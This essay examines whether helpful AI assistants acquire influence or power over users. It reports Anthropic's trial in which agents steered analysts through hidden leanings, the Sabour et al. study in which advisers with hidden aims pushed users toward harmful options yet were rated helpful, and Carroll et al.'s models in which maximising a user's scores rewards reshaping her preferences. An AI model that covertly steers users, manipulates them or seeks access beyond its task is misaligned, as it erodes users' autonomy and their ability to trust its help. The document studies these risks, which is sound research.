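# When being maximally helpful requires acquiring influence over the user

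## Helpfulness, influence and power: the terms of the question

An AI assistant is a software agent that people direct in ordinary language. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines its function as planning and carrying out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with what the user expects. Early assistants answered simple questions and set timers. Current ones also read their users' mail, fill in forms, make bookings and remember earlier conversations. These abilities make an assistant more useful, but they also give it, or the company that runs it (the provider), more say over what the user sees and does.

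Some hold that helping a user involves having influence over her, so a system built to help will have reason to gather more influence over time. Others hold that an assistant can help fully and still leave the user in control of her own affairs. The two sides often talk past each other because "help" and "power" each have several meanings.

### A job offer in another city

Suppose a user, Ruth, has been offered a job in another city and has two weeks to answer. Her assistant reads her mail, keeps her calendar and gives advice when she asks. It finds the contract among her attachments, compares rents and reminds her of the deadline. While doing this, it can affect her decision in three ways.

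The assistant can steer Ruth's choice. When she asks what it thinks, it can open with the higher salary or with her father, who lives nearby and is getting old. It can also steer the outcome after giving advice. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people interact with language models, points out that once a user has made a decision and asks an assistant to execute it, the response can determine whether the action happens and what the finished document does. If Ruth asks for a letter requesting another week and the draft reads like a polite refusal, the assistant has changed the outcome even though she had already decided.

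The assistant can filter what reaches Ruth, which is gatekeeping. Ruth gets forty messages a day and reads a summary. A future colleague writes that the team may face cuts. The assistant can put that message at the top of the summary or leave it unread in the archive, and either way it has offered no opinion about the job.

The assistant can also gather context and access. It can compare rents better if it knows her income, which is easiest to find in her bank account. To hold a flat for her, it needs authority to pay a deposit. Each permission is reasonable when she grants it, but it stays in place after she has answered the offer unless somebody remembers to withdraw it.

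### Influence and power

An assistant's influence is the difference it makes to what the user believes, wants or does, compared with having no assistant. This definition draws on two papers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare a system with an inaction policy, an imaginary stand-in that does nothing at every step. On their definition, the system influences a person if her way of evaluating things develops differently from how it would have developed under the stand-in. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes the same kind of comparison for behaviour, with what the person would do without an adviser as the baseline. If Ruth would accept the job with probability 0.4 on her own and 0.7 with the assistant, the assistant's influence on that decision is 0.3.

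An assistant's help can be measured against a silent assistant or against no assistant at all, and the two baselines give different results. Ruth stopped opening her own mail a year ago, so if her assistant fell silent, she would not learn of the offer. If she had never had an assistant, she would have read it herself. Measured against silence, nearly everything the assistant does looks like a large benefit. The no-assistant baseline avoids this problem but, as Oberman concedes, it treats the user's unassisted competence as fixed, when in fact it fades with disuse.

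Influence can be good or bad under this definition. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. Manipulation is a narrower category, influence that works by deceiving the user or bypassing her judgment, though philosophers disagree about exactly what counts.

Influence is a difference the assistant makes, whereas power is an ability. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, and says an agent has more of it when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Two positions are easiest to compare when one offers everything the other does and more. This is roughly true of an assistant that can read and send Ruth's mail compared with one that can only read it, since the first can always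 decline to send. Many other comparisons have no clear answer. An assistant with access to only her bank account can do things that one with access to only her calendar can't, and vice versa.

Oberman measures an adviser's power by the largest shift away from the person's default course that any choice of messages could produce. An assistant that could have talked Ruth out of the job therefore has that power even if it only ever reported the rents. He deliberately measures the human's power differently, by what she can still guarantee for herself whatever the adviser says.

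The assistant can gain power without Ruth losing any. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over someone, roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things. He borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, but with their consent and for their good, and it would be odd to say that this disempowers them. Ruth's assistant may be in a similar position when it books her flights. Domination means being subject to a power that someone else could use at will, and it raises the question of whether such power is objectionable even when nobody uses it.

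Power-seeking is choosing an action because it increases one's own power, beyond what was granted for the task. Both conditions matter. If Ruth asks whether she can afford to move, and the assistant requests read access to her bank account, it would gain power, but the task calls for it. If it also requests the right to make payments because this might be useful one day, that looks like power-seeking. Motive is hard to establish in practice, since an observer sees the request but not what produced it. A tester can get partial evidence by offering two equally good ways to complete a task, one of which brings extra permissions, and recording which one the assistant takes.

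### Three readings of helpfulness

The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several candidates for what AI systems should align with, including a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, and her interests. For assistants, it is enough to distinguish three meanings of "helpful": doing what the user asked, earning the user's approval, and leaving the user better off by some stated standard.

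Doing what a user asks and serving her interests usually require the same action. They differ when Ruth, excited about a job offer, tells her assistant to write a warm acceptance letter. She hasn't noticed that the contract in her mail requires her to repay her moving costs if she leaves within two years.

An assistant that does what Ruth asked writes the letter. (A generous interpreter might say she only meant to accept the contract as she understood it, in which case the assistant should mention the clause too.) An assistant that aims at her approval writes the letter, congratulates her, and may well leave out the clause to avoid spoiling the moment. If the assistant aims to leave her better off, its actions depend on the standard it uses. If the standard is what she would choose with full information, it tells her about the clause before writing the letter. If the standard is her lifetime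 earnings, it writes the letter and perhaps argues her out of any second thoughts. If the standard is closeness to her family, it might stall. Saying that an assistant leaves people better off therefore doesn't mean much until someone names the standard, and it matters a good deal who chose it.

Developers don't all interpret helpfulness the same way. Gabriel and colleagues observe that existing methods for aligning AI systems rely heavily on human preferences, for example by giving users what their choices or clicks suggest they want. This is close to treating helpfulness as approval. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, write that helpfulness is not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They ask the model to balance the user's immediate desires, her deeper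 goals, her right to decide matters within her own life, and her long-term wellbeing. This combines doing what she asked with leaving her better off. In Ruth's case the two can conflict, and the model must then judge how to balance them.

### Help as a decision process

Formal work on these questions mostly uses one model, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some *state*, which for Ruth's assistant might include the contents of her inbox, the days left before the deadline and what she believes about the job. The assistant picks an *action*, such as forwarding a message, drafting a letter or saying nothing. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* gives each step a score, and a *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in which state. The choice of reward function represents a reading of helpfulness.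 The score could be 1 when Ruth gets the letter she asked for, her rating of the conversation, or some measure of how her life goes.

The agent's objective is the expected total of these scores, with later ones counting for less:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. With γ at 0.99, it counts for about 0.90. The agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. This matters for influence because trust and access usually require some sacrifice now and bring benefits later, so an assistant that counts only the present exchange has nothing to gain from being more trusted next month.

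An *assistance game* adds a second decision-maker to the plain decision process. The two players, a human and an assistant, share one reward function that only the human knows. *AssistanceZero (2025)*, a paper on solving such games at larger scale, credits the idea to Fern and colleagues and to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The assistant starts with probabilities over what the human might want and revises them as it watches her act. Both players gain when the assistant gets this right, so the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, even though the objective doesn't explicitly reward either.

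Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot, which moves second, can make 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips. A robot with no initial expectation about her preference would then infer that she prefers paperclips, perhaps strongly, and make 90 more, for a joint total of about 47.8. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Her own move is worth 0.04 less, but the total is over 3 higher because her choice informed the robot.

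In an assistance game, the assistant has no interests of its own, so it gathers access or influence only because it expects this to raise the human's reward. That makes the game a clean setting for testing whether the aim of helping can by itself produce power-seeking. The human's preferences are also fixed from the start, so the assistant can learn them but can't change them. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption by letting the reward function change in response to what the system does.

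### Entanglement and separability

The entanglement thesis is that good help brings power-seeking with it. It bundles together three claims, each bolder than the one before:

- (a) Helping requires having influence over the user.
- (b) The aim of helping gives an assistant reason to seek more influence.
- (c) Assistants as now built do seek it.

The separability thesis is that an assistant can be fully helpful without power-seeking. Someone who holds it has a different reply to each claim.

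Claim (a) is nearly trivial if any difference counts as influence, since an assistant that saves Ruth an hour has changed what she does with that hour. The version worth arguing about concerns influence on the content of her decisions. A separabilist can reply that an assistant can inform a choice and carry it out without pushing it one way. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a revision of the company's published rules for its models, takes roughly this position, saying that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. Strictly, this rules out only one kind of influence. A separabilist can also grant (a), because needing some influence is no reason to want more. For example, an assistant that can see Ruth's calendar can schedule her interviews without also seeing her bank balance.

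Claim (b) depends on whether more influence would help the assistant achieve its aim, and often it would. Tarsney, who counts information as a form of power, shows that free information never narrows an idealised agent's options, since the agent can always act as if it had not received it. This is one instance of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) splits that thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that, for a wide range of goals, certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to come about. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Claim (b) relies on the idea behind Goal Realization. Predicting what an assistant will do also requires something like Goal Pursuit, which needs its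 own argument.

The separabilist replies that (b) depends on how one writes the aim. If the standard for Ruth being better off includes her control over her own affairs, then influence gained by reducing that control counts as a loss. Askell and colleagues go further. They want Claude to help because it cares about the people involved, not because it values helpfulness for its own sake, and they ask it not to foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. The deciding questions are whether anyone can write such an aim precisely enough to train on, and whether an assistant that follows it stays as useful.

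Claim (c) is empirical, and two other things can be mistaken for it. First, users give influence away without any prompting. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with an assistant, has a category for interactions in which a user outsources value-laden decisions or actions to it. If Ruth writes "you decide", her assistant gains power without seeking it. Second, the provider may be seeking influence. Gabriel and colleagues warn that commercial incentives can lead to systems aimed at keeping users engaged or dependent. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI makes a commitment about its intention to optimise responses for user benefit and not revenue, which is relevant to the provider's motives but can't settle how trained models behave.

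A separabilist could even accept (c) and keep the thesis. Suppose assistants do seek extra permissions, but only because of a quirk of training that developers could remove without making the assistants less helpful. Then (c) would be true, but helpfulness would not be the cause. Evidence of seeking supports entanglement only to the extent that removing the seeking also makes the assistants less helpful.

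## Whether advice can avoid steering the user's choice

The separabilist's first reply was that an assistant can inform a choice without pushing it one way. There is an argument, older than AI assistants, that no adviser can do this. It starts from *Nudge* (2008), in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine the director of a school food service who discovers that children eat more of whatever she displays prominently. She can arrange the food to make the children healthier, to earn the most money, or at random, but she has to arrange it somehow. Thaler and Sunstein call people in her position choice architects, including a doctor who describes alternative treatments to a patient.

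### The argument that every adviser steers

Applied to advice, the argument has three premises:

- *Selection:* an adviser must choose which options and considerations to mention, and in what order.
- *Effect:* what an adviser mentions, and in what order, affects what people choose.
- *Steering:* to affect someone's choice through one's own selection is to steer it.

If all three hold, every adviser steers.

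An assistant that answers in sentences can hardly avoid selecting what to include. Ruth can do some of the selecting herself by asking for every flat below a certain rent, cheapest first, so that the assistant follows her rule instead of its own. This works when the options can be listed and she already knows what matters to her, but not when she asks "what should I think about before I say yes?", because she asks that when she has no rule to give. The assistant could decline to answer, but that wouldn't help her.

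Effect is an empirical claim, and its truth varies with the person. If Ruth has firmly decided never to live far from her father, the order of a list won't change her decision. Suppose instead that she is undecided, with the same unaided probability of 0.4 as before. If the assistant lists the considerations with the salary first, the probability rises to 0.55. If it lists the same considerations with her father first, the probability falls to 0.35. The assistant could choose the order at random, putting the salary first a quarter of the time, which would bring the average back to 0.4 (0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0.35). It would then have no influence on her decision on average, but Ruth would still read one of the two lists and be influenced by its order.

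Matching the unaided figure is a strange goal in any case. If the assistant finds the clause about repaying moving costs, and her probability of accepting falls to 0.2, the assistant has influenced her greatly and she would probably be grateful. She should worry about the gap of 0.20 between two orderings of the same facts, because nothing about the job accounts for it. A sensible standard of neutrality would require an adviser to keep that gap small, without limiting how far the facts themselves may move her.

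The weakest premise is Steering. Steering a choice normally means aiming at an outcome, but an adviser can influence a choice without doing so, as when a doctor describes treatments in alphabetical order. Influence can therefore be unavoidable without being intended. A defender of the argument can reply that the doctor's influence is unintended only because she doesn't know that the order matters. Once she learns that patients favour the treatment they hear about first, choosing any order, including the alphabetical one, means deciding which treatment to favour.

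That answer fails to distinguish what an adviser foresees from what she aims at. One way to separate them is to ask whether she would have listed the options in the same order if that order had favored a different choice. A doctor who lists treatments alphabetically would keep the order, but a doctor on commission would change it.

The test is harder to apply to a language model, which learns its habits of ordering in training. If training rewarded answers that users liked or acted on, the effect on users may explain the order even though no person chose it. Showing that nobody intended a push therefore gives Ruth little reassurance that there isn't one. The argument also doesn't establish how large the effect is, since it would hold whether ordering moved people by one percentage point or by seventy.

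### Persuasion, nudges and manipulation

Even if some influence is unavoidable, an adviser may be able to choose which kind to use. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons that she can examine and reject, and when it works, it works because she finds them good. A nudge, as Thaler and Sunstein define it, is a feature of the choice setting that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". This definition covers both a reminder about Ruth's deadline, which gives her information, and a draft reply that already contains the word "accept", which relies on her not bothering to change it.

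In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how she decides. Manipulation depends on her not seeing how it works, whereas persuasion and coercion are open, since she can see the reasons or the threat.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have correct settings. Beliefs should be true, and emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulator tries to move someone's levers away from the settings that the manipulator regards as correct. Noggle applies a similar idea in *Manipulation, Salience, and Nudges* (2018), where he argues that nudges that work by making something stand out aren't manipulative if that thing deserves the attention.

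The accounts lead to different conclusions in Ruth's case. If the assistant writes "after everything your father has done for you" to make her feel guiltier than the situation warrants, it is trying to produce a misplaced emotion, which Noggle counts as manipulation. But Ruth can see that the sentence is meant to make her feel guilty, so it is hard to explain what is wrong with it if manipulation requires concealment. Now suppose the assistant moves the repayment clause to the top of her summary without telling her, because it knows she rarely reads past the second line. This is covert and makes use of a weakness, so it comes close to manipulation for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, but not for Noggle, because the clause belongs at the top.

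Both accounts need adjusting for software. Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own standards, so a sincere fanatic doesn't manipulate anyone when he spreads his fanaticism. It is unclear what a language model's own standards would be. The natural substitute is the user's standards, which means asking whether the assistant gives something more weight than Ruth would give it on reflection. The concealment account requires an intention, which is just as hard to find in a model, but it suggests checking whether the answer would still influence Ruth if she knew exactly how it was put together. The repayment clause would still influence her, while the pre-written "accept" probably wouldn't.

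### When changing the person is the service

Some people pay a teacher, therapist or diet coach to steer them, and one who left clients exactly as they were would be failing at the job.

A good physics teacher sometimes sets a problem whose obvious answer is wrong. She expects the class to fall for it, says nothing, and uses the mistake to teach the principle. Her influence is intentional, hidden while it lasts, and dependent on a predictable weakness in reasoning. Taken literally, the concealment account implies that she manipulates her students. Noggle's account may imply the same, because she tries to get them to believe something false for ten minutes. Two things seem to excuse her: she reveals the trap at the end of the lesson, and the students would endorse the method if it were explained to them.

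In motivational interviewing, which the psychologist William Miller first developed for problem drinkers, the counsellor draws out and reflects back a client's own reasons for changing and dwells less on her reasons for staying the same. This is selection in the sense of the argument above, and the counsellor intends its effect. When counsellors shouldn't take a side, such as when a client is deciding whether to donate a kidney, they use a different procedure and explore the pros and cons of each option evenly. Practitioners therefore distinguish steering from helping someone decide, and can choose to do either. But Miller and Gary Rose, reviewing the evidence in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance* (2015), concluded that the even-handed procedure tends to lower commitment to change in people who are ambivalent, so a counsellor can follow a neutral procedure and still shift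 the result.

A diet coach shows how far the client's consent reaches. If a user asks an assistant to keep her off sugar, it can list the salads first and leave dessert out of the dinner plan. These are nudges, but she ordered them. If it tells her that a biscuit will take a week off her life, it is lying to her in the service of her own goal, and hiring a coach didn't authorise that. Agreeing to a destination isn't agreeing to every means of getting there. (Lasting changes in what a person wants raise further problems, since she may later endorse a change that she would have refused beforehand.)

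A general-purpose assistant is mostly in a different position from all three. Ruth asked for help with a decision without naming a direction, and most people who give work to an AI agent haven't named one either.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with a random opinion

When experts hand tasks to an agent, the usual assumption is that the agent does the labour and the experts still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests that assumption in a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. Anthropic published the trial in October 2026 and summarised it in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

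Each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data about an invented farming cooperative called Greenfields. The cooperative subsidises an advisory service that its members can join if they like. Its board wants to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it, and will extend it if it raises productivity by about 3 to 4%. The board hasn't said what it means by productivity. On the way to a recommendation the analyst has to settle four matters, each with two defensible answers, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

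- The outcome can be crop yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of money spent on running the farm.
- The comparison can use difference-in-differences, which compares how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or it can compare their levels directly and adjust for other differences between them.
- The estimate can cover the enrolled farms only, or the full membership.
- Each farm can count equally, or farms that produce more can count for more.

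For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip set which answer the participant's agent would favour, without the participant knowing. The agent received its leanings in hidden instructions that also required it to stay honest. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent could not falsify anything and had to change its position if the data clearly went against it.

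An analyst may agree with an ordinary adviser because the adviser is right or because both learned the same habits from the same textbooks. Here a coin flip chose each agent's side, so neither explanation can account for agreement above 50%, the rate expected if the agents had no effect. Participants matched their agent's side 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions. The gap between groups whose agents leaned opposite ways was therefore 72 percentage points (86 minus 14, p < 0.001). This is the same kind of quantity as the gap of 0.20 in Ruth's example, and far larger, though here the two groups heard different arguments and not just a different order.

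Having their own view helped participants only somewhat. Of those who took a side before the agent disagreed with it, 60% then switched, according to KIberblick. Participants were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect.

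The result for the final recommendation was weaker. An agent that leaned towards extending the service raised the share of participants who recommended this by 17 percentage points, which missed the conventional significance cut-off of 0.05 (p = 0.069). The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on one recommendation from each of 50 people, and the result is compatible with anything from no effect to one of roughly 35 points. The trial also did not clearly show agents talking participants into a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate (a difference of 23 points, p = 0.110).

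This is not reassuring, because the earlier decisions had largely produced the recommendation by the time a participant reached it. Each of the four decisions can move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold is only 3 to 4%. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's random leanings alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. They label this analysis exploratory, meaning they hadn't committed to it in advance, so it deserves less weight than the 72 points. But it is clear how an agent could have settled many of the recommendations without ever mentioning them, by helping to choose how to measure a harvest.

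Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that nobody guessed that the agent's positions had been assigned, and that participants who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest. The agent may have persuaded participants, who then forgot where the arguments came from, or they may have gone along to save effort and found reasons when asked. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

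The agent's conduct falls between rational persuasion and manipulation. It told no lies, and a competent analyst might have accepted each argument it gave. But it rarely explained why another competent analyst would choose differently, and in 77% of decisions, according to KIberblick, it stated its side before the participant had taken one. A coin flip decided which arguments the participant would hear, so one option stood out far more than its merits warranted. By Noggle's standard for salience, that is a fault regardless of who is responsible for it.

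One objection is that the participants did nothing unreasonable. If both answers are defensible, taking the agent's suggestion saves time without reducing accuracy. That is true of each decision on its own, but the board at Greenfields thinks it hired an analyst to judge what productivity should mean for its members, when a coin flip mostly decided it.

The result may not fully carry over to ordinary use, where assistants aren't instructed to favour one side as this agent was. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming, so they may have had weaker views than they would in their own field. Just under a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Anthropic's team registered its analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. However, an agent can have leanings without being assigned any. KIberblick reports that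 when the researchers ran the agent without instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial, the coin meant that different analysts were pushed in different directions, but ordinary users of one model would all tend to be pushed the same way. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that many teams could then reach a consensus that only looks independent, including in AI safety research.

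### The same agent also seems to have improved the work

IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the AI agent had severe flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If that is right, an analyst who refused the agent to keep her judgment independent would have been more likely to make serious mistakes.

The comparison is much weaker evidence than the coin flips. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese report, says that the researchers recruited 61 analysts, of whom 11 chose to work without AI. The percentages therefore amount to about 6 flawed analyses out of 11 without AI and 3 out of 50 with it. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but people who turn down a coding agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, in how they write code or in how seriously they take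 a paid task. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

Other evidence, however, links more delegation to lower-quality work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) had 20 professionals think aloud while using an agent on a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they completed less of the test. The study was small, and participants chose how much to delegate.

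Expertise gave some protection in Iqbal's study and no reliable protection in Anthropic's. A likely reason is that an expert can find the error in an invalid solution, but choosing yield per hectare isn't an error. An expert who checks the agent's work carefully will find nothing wrong, sign it, and never notice that she had a decision to make. The Greenfields result is awkward for both sides of the larger debate. The help and the influence came from the same agent in the same hour, as one would expect from the entanglement thesis. But an agent might be able to reduce coding errors without giving one-sided advice about how to weight farms.

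### Advisers with a hidden aim

Herdağdelen and colleagues' agent favoured options that were as good as the alternatives. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied advisers that favoured worse ones. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers. Each person worked through three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication, an online clothing platform) or about emotional difficulties (low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend, criticism at work). Every decision had one option designed to be best and three designed to be worse. For purchases, the worse options were a product that didn't exist, one that was excessive, and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. For emotional difficulties, they were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

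One adviser tried to benefit the user. A second had a hidden aim, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. The researchers published a later version of the study in *PNAS* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how they wrote the aim into the instructions. The adviser would score 100 points if the user ended up with the option it was secretly promoting, 50 for another inferior option and 0 for the best one. It also had the user's personality profile and at least ten turns of conversation to work with.

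In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second adviser and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in 61.4% of cases with the second adviser, 59.6% with the third and 28.3% with the neutral one, although the preprint's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral adviser. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the journal version, the odds of preferring the inferior option rose roughly five- to eightfold.

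The tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched, and in the financial scenarios they made the adviser easier to spot. There, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without prompting, compared with 13.2% for the adviser that had only the hidden aim. Because the scoring rule was enough by itself to steer people, an assistant trained towards some goal other than the user's benefit would not need to be taught tactics to do the same.

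Most participants still called these advisers helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4% called the adviser with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral adviser. The difference was larger for purchases, at 86.8% for the adviser with a hidden aim and 97.5% for the neutral one. These results are evidence against the reading of helpfulness, among the three, that equates it with the user's approval. A developer who collected only satisfaction ratings in the emotional scenarios could not have told which adviser was working against its users.

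The neutral adviser's results also bear on whether good intentions remove influence. In purchasing decisions, people switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases after talking to it, and to a harmful one in at least 28.3%. Some of these switches may have been ordinary second thoughts rather than effects of the adviser, and the study can't separate the two because every participant had an adviser. The decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by choosing badly.

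Sabour and colleagues could show harm because their experiment had a best answer built in. Anthropic's trial had two defensible answers, so it couldn't show harm, but unlike theirs it could show that people also follow an honest adviser that isn't working against them. Forbidding deception would have prevented some of what happened in Sabour and colleagues' experiment and almost nothing in Anthropic's.

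### Asking first and arguing both sides

Anthropic's researchers accept that an agent must select and order what it presents, and they propose ways to reduce the effect on the user's choice. An agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own, present the strongest case for each option, or flag judgment calls as they come up. KIberblick turns these into habits for users, such as writing down which way they lean before prompting and recording which alternatives the agent raised. Turner, who works with data, thinks a carefully written instruction file can get an agent to make its judgment calls explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

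Asking for the user's view first addresses the problem that the agent usually spoke before the analyst had a position. The trial gives a rough idea of how much this might help. Among participants who had already taken a side, 40% kept it when the agent disagreed, whereas only 14% of all analytical decisions went against the agent's lean. But those participants had volunteered their views, and people who form one because a program demands it may hold it less firmly. An assistant that aims for approval could also use the answer to flatter the user. If Ruth says she is inclined to accept, for example, it might respond by listing reasons to accept.

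Arguing both sides more directly addresses the problem at Greenfields, where, according to KIberblick, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions. But it suits only questions on which both answers are defensible. An assistant that gave Ruth the best case for ignoring the repayment clause would mislead her about the relative strength of the arguments. So the assistant must first judge which questions are open, and that judgment can also be biased. Given Miller and Rose's finding, even a balanced list of pros and cons may favour leaving things as they are.

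Flagging has a similar difficulty. An agent makes many small choices in an hour of coding, and an analyst who reviewed them all would lose most of the time she had saved. If the agent flags only some, it is again selecting what she sees. With flagging, though, the user can make part of the selection herself by setting a rule in advance. The analyst at Greenfields could have told her agent to stop and ask whenever a choice might move the estimate across the board's threshold of 3 to 4%. The agent would then probably have brought her all four decisions that were settled by the coins.

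## Help that changes what the user wants

The analysts at Greenfields wanted a sound recommendation for the board from the start of the hour to the end. Someone who uses an assistant for years may come to want different things, and the assistant may be part of the reason. Her preferences are then no longer a fixed standard for judging its help.

### Which Alice should the assistant serve?

Carroll and colleagues begin with a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now. If it orders the food, her earlier instruction was worthless, because she gave it for this kind of moment. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between present and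 future selves. It also raises the harder problem of how a user can decide for herself when the system she relies on keeps shaping her preferences.

In a second, harder version of the example, developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and really is satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

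Alice may not have changed at all. She may have valued her health throughout and just been hungry that evening. Carroll and colleagues agree that hunger, or a new belief about the facts, shouldn't generally count as a change of preference. But current methods learn what people want from their feedback, which mixes preferences with moods, beliefs and biases that nobody can reliably separate. Even if Alice's underlying preferences are stable, her assistant can't observe them directly and will have to deal with what looks like change.

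### A decision process in which the scores can change

Carroll and colleagues' model is called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It keeps the states and actions of the ordinary process, written s and a, and differs in three parts:

- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the user. Each one, written θ, includes anything about her that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.

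- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the user in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

A user in one cognitive state can score steps that take place when she is in a different one. For example, Alice today has a view about what her assistant should do for her next year, even if her cognitive state has changed by then.

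A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal by the scores of every cognitive state the user could reach. Somebody must then decide which states' scores count, and that decision is the objective. An objective creates an *incentive for influence* if every policy that is optimal under it influences the user's cognitive state relative to the inaction policy. This definition doesn't require the system to intend anything, so it avoids the problem of finding intentions in a language model, but it also covers accidental side effects.

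### How three steps make a conspiracy theorist

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an assistant can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he reverts when the assistant stops. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown them at 100. The figure of 10 comes from another example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

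Suppose the assistant maximises Bob's scores as he gives them at each step. The best plan depends on how many steps it looks ahead:

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show the material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

No mixture of the two actions beats the better plan in any row. With one or two steps the assistant leaves Bob alone, and with three it converts him. If it instead plans over an unlimited number of steps with discount factor γ, it converts him once γ exceeds 0.55, the point where −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) equals 10/(1 − γ). Oberman's model of advice also has a patience threshold. The assistant only adds up Bob's own scores, so it doesn't need to like conspiracy theories or want power over him to reach this result.

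Replacing −100 with a larger penalty would not settle the question. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could choose a penalty so large that the calculation never favors converting him, but the converted Bob could then raise his own score in response, and the two could continue this way indefinitely. The calculation depends on comparing scores given by two different versions of a person, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such comparisons.

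Adding up scores this way can also favor influencing a user whose original and altered selves both prefer inaction. In another of their examples, she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and at 25 and 20 in her altered state, so she prefers inaction by 5 points in both. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her first and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The assistant earns more by influencing her because her altered self gives both actions higher scores.

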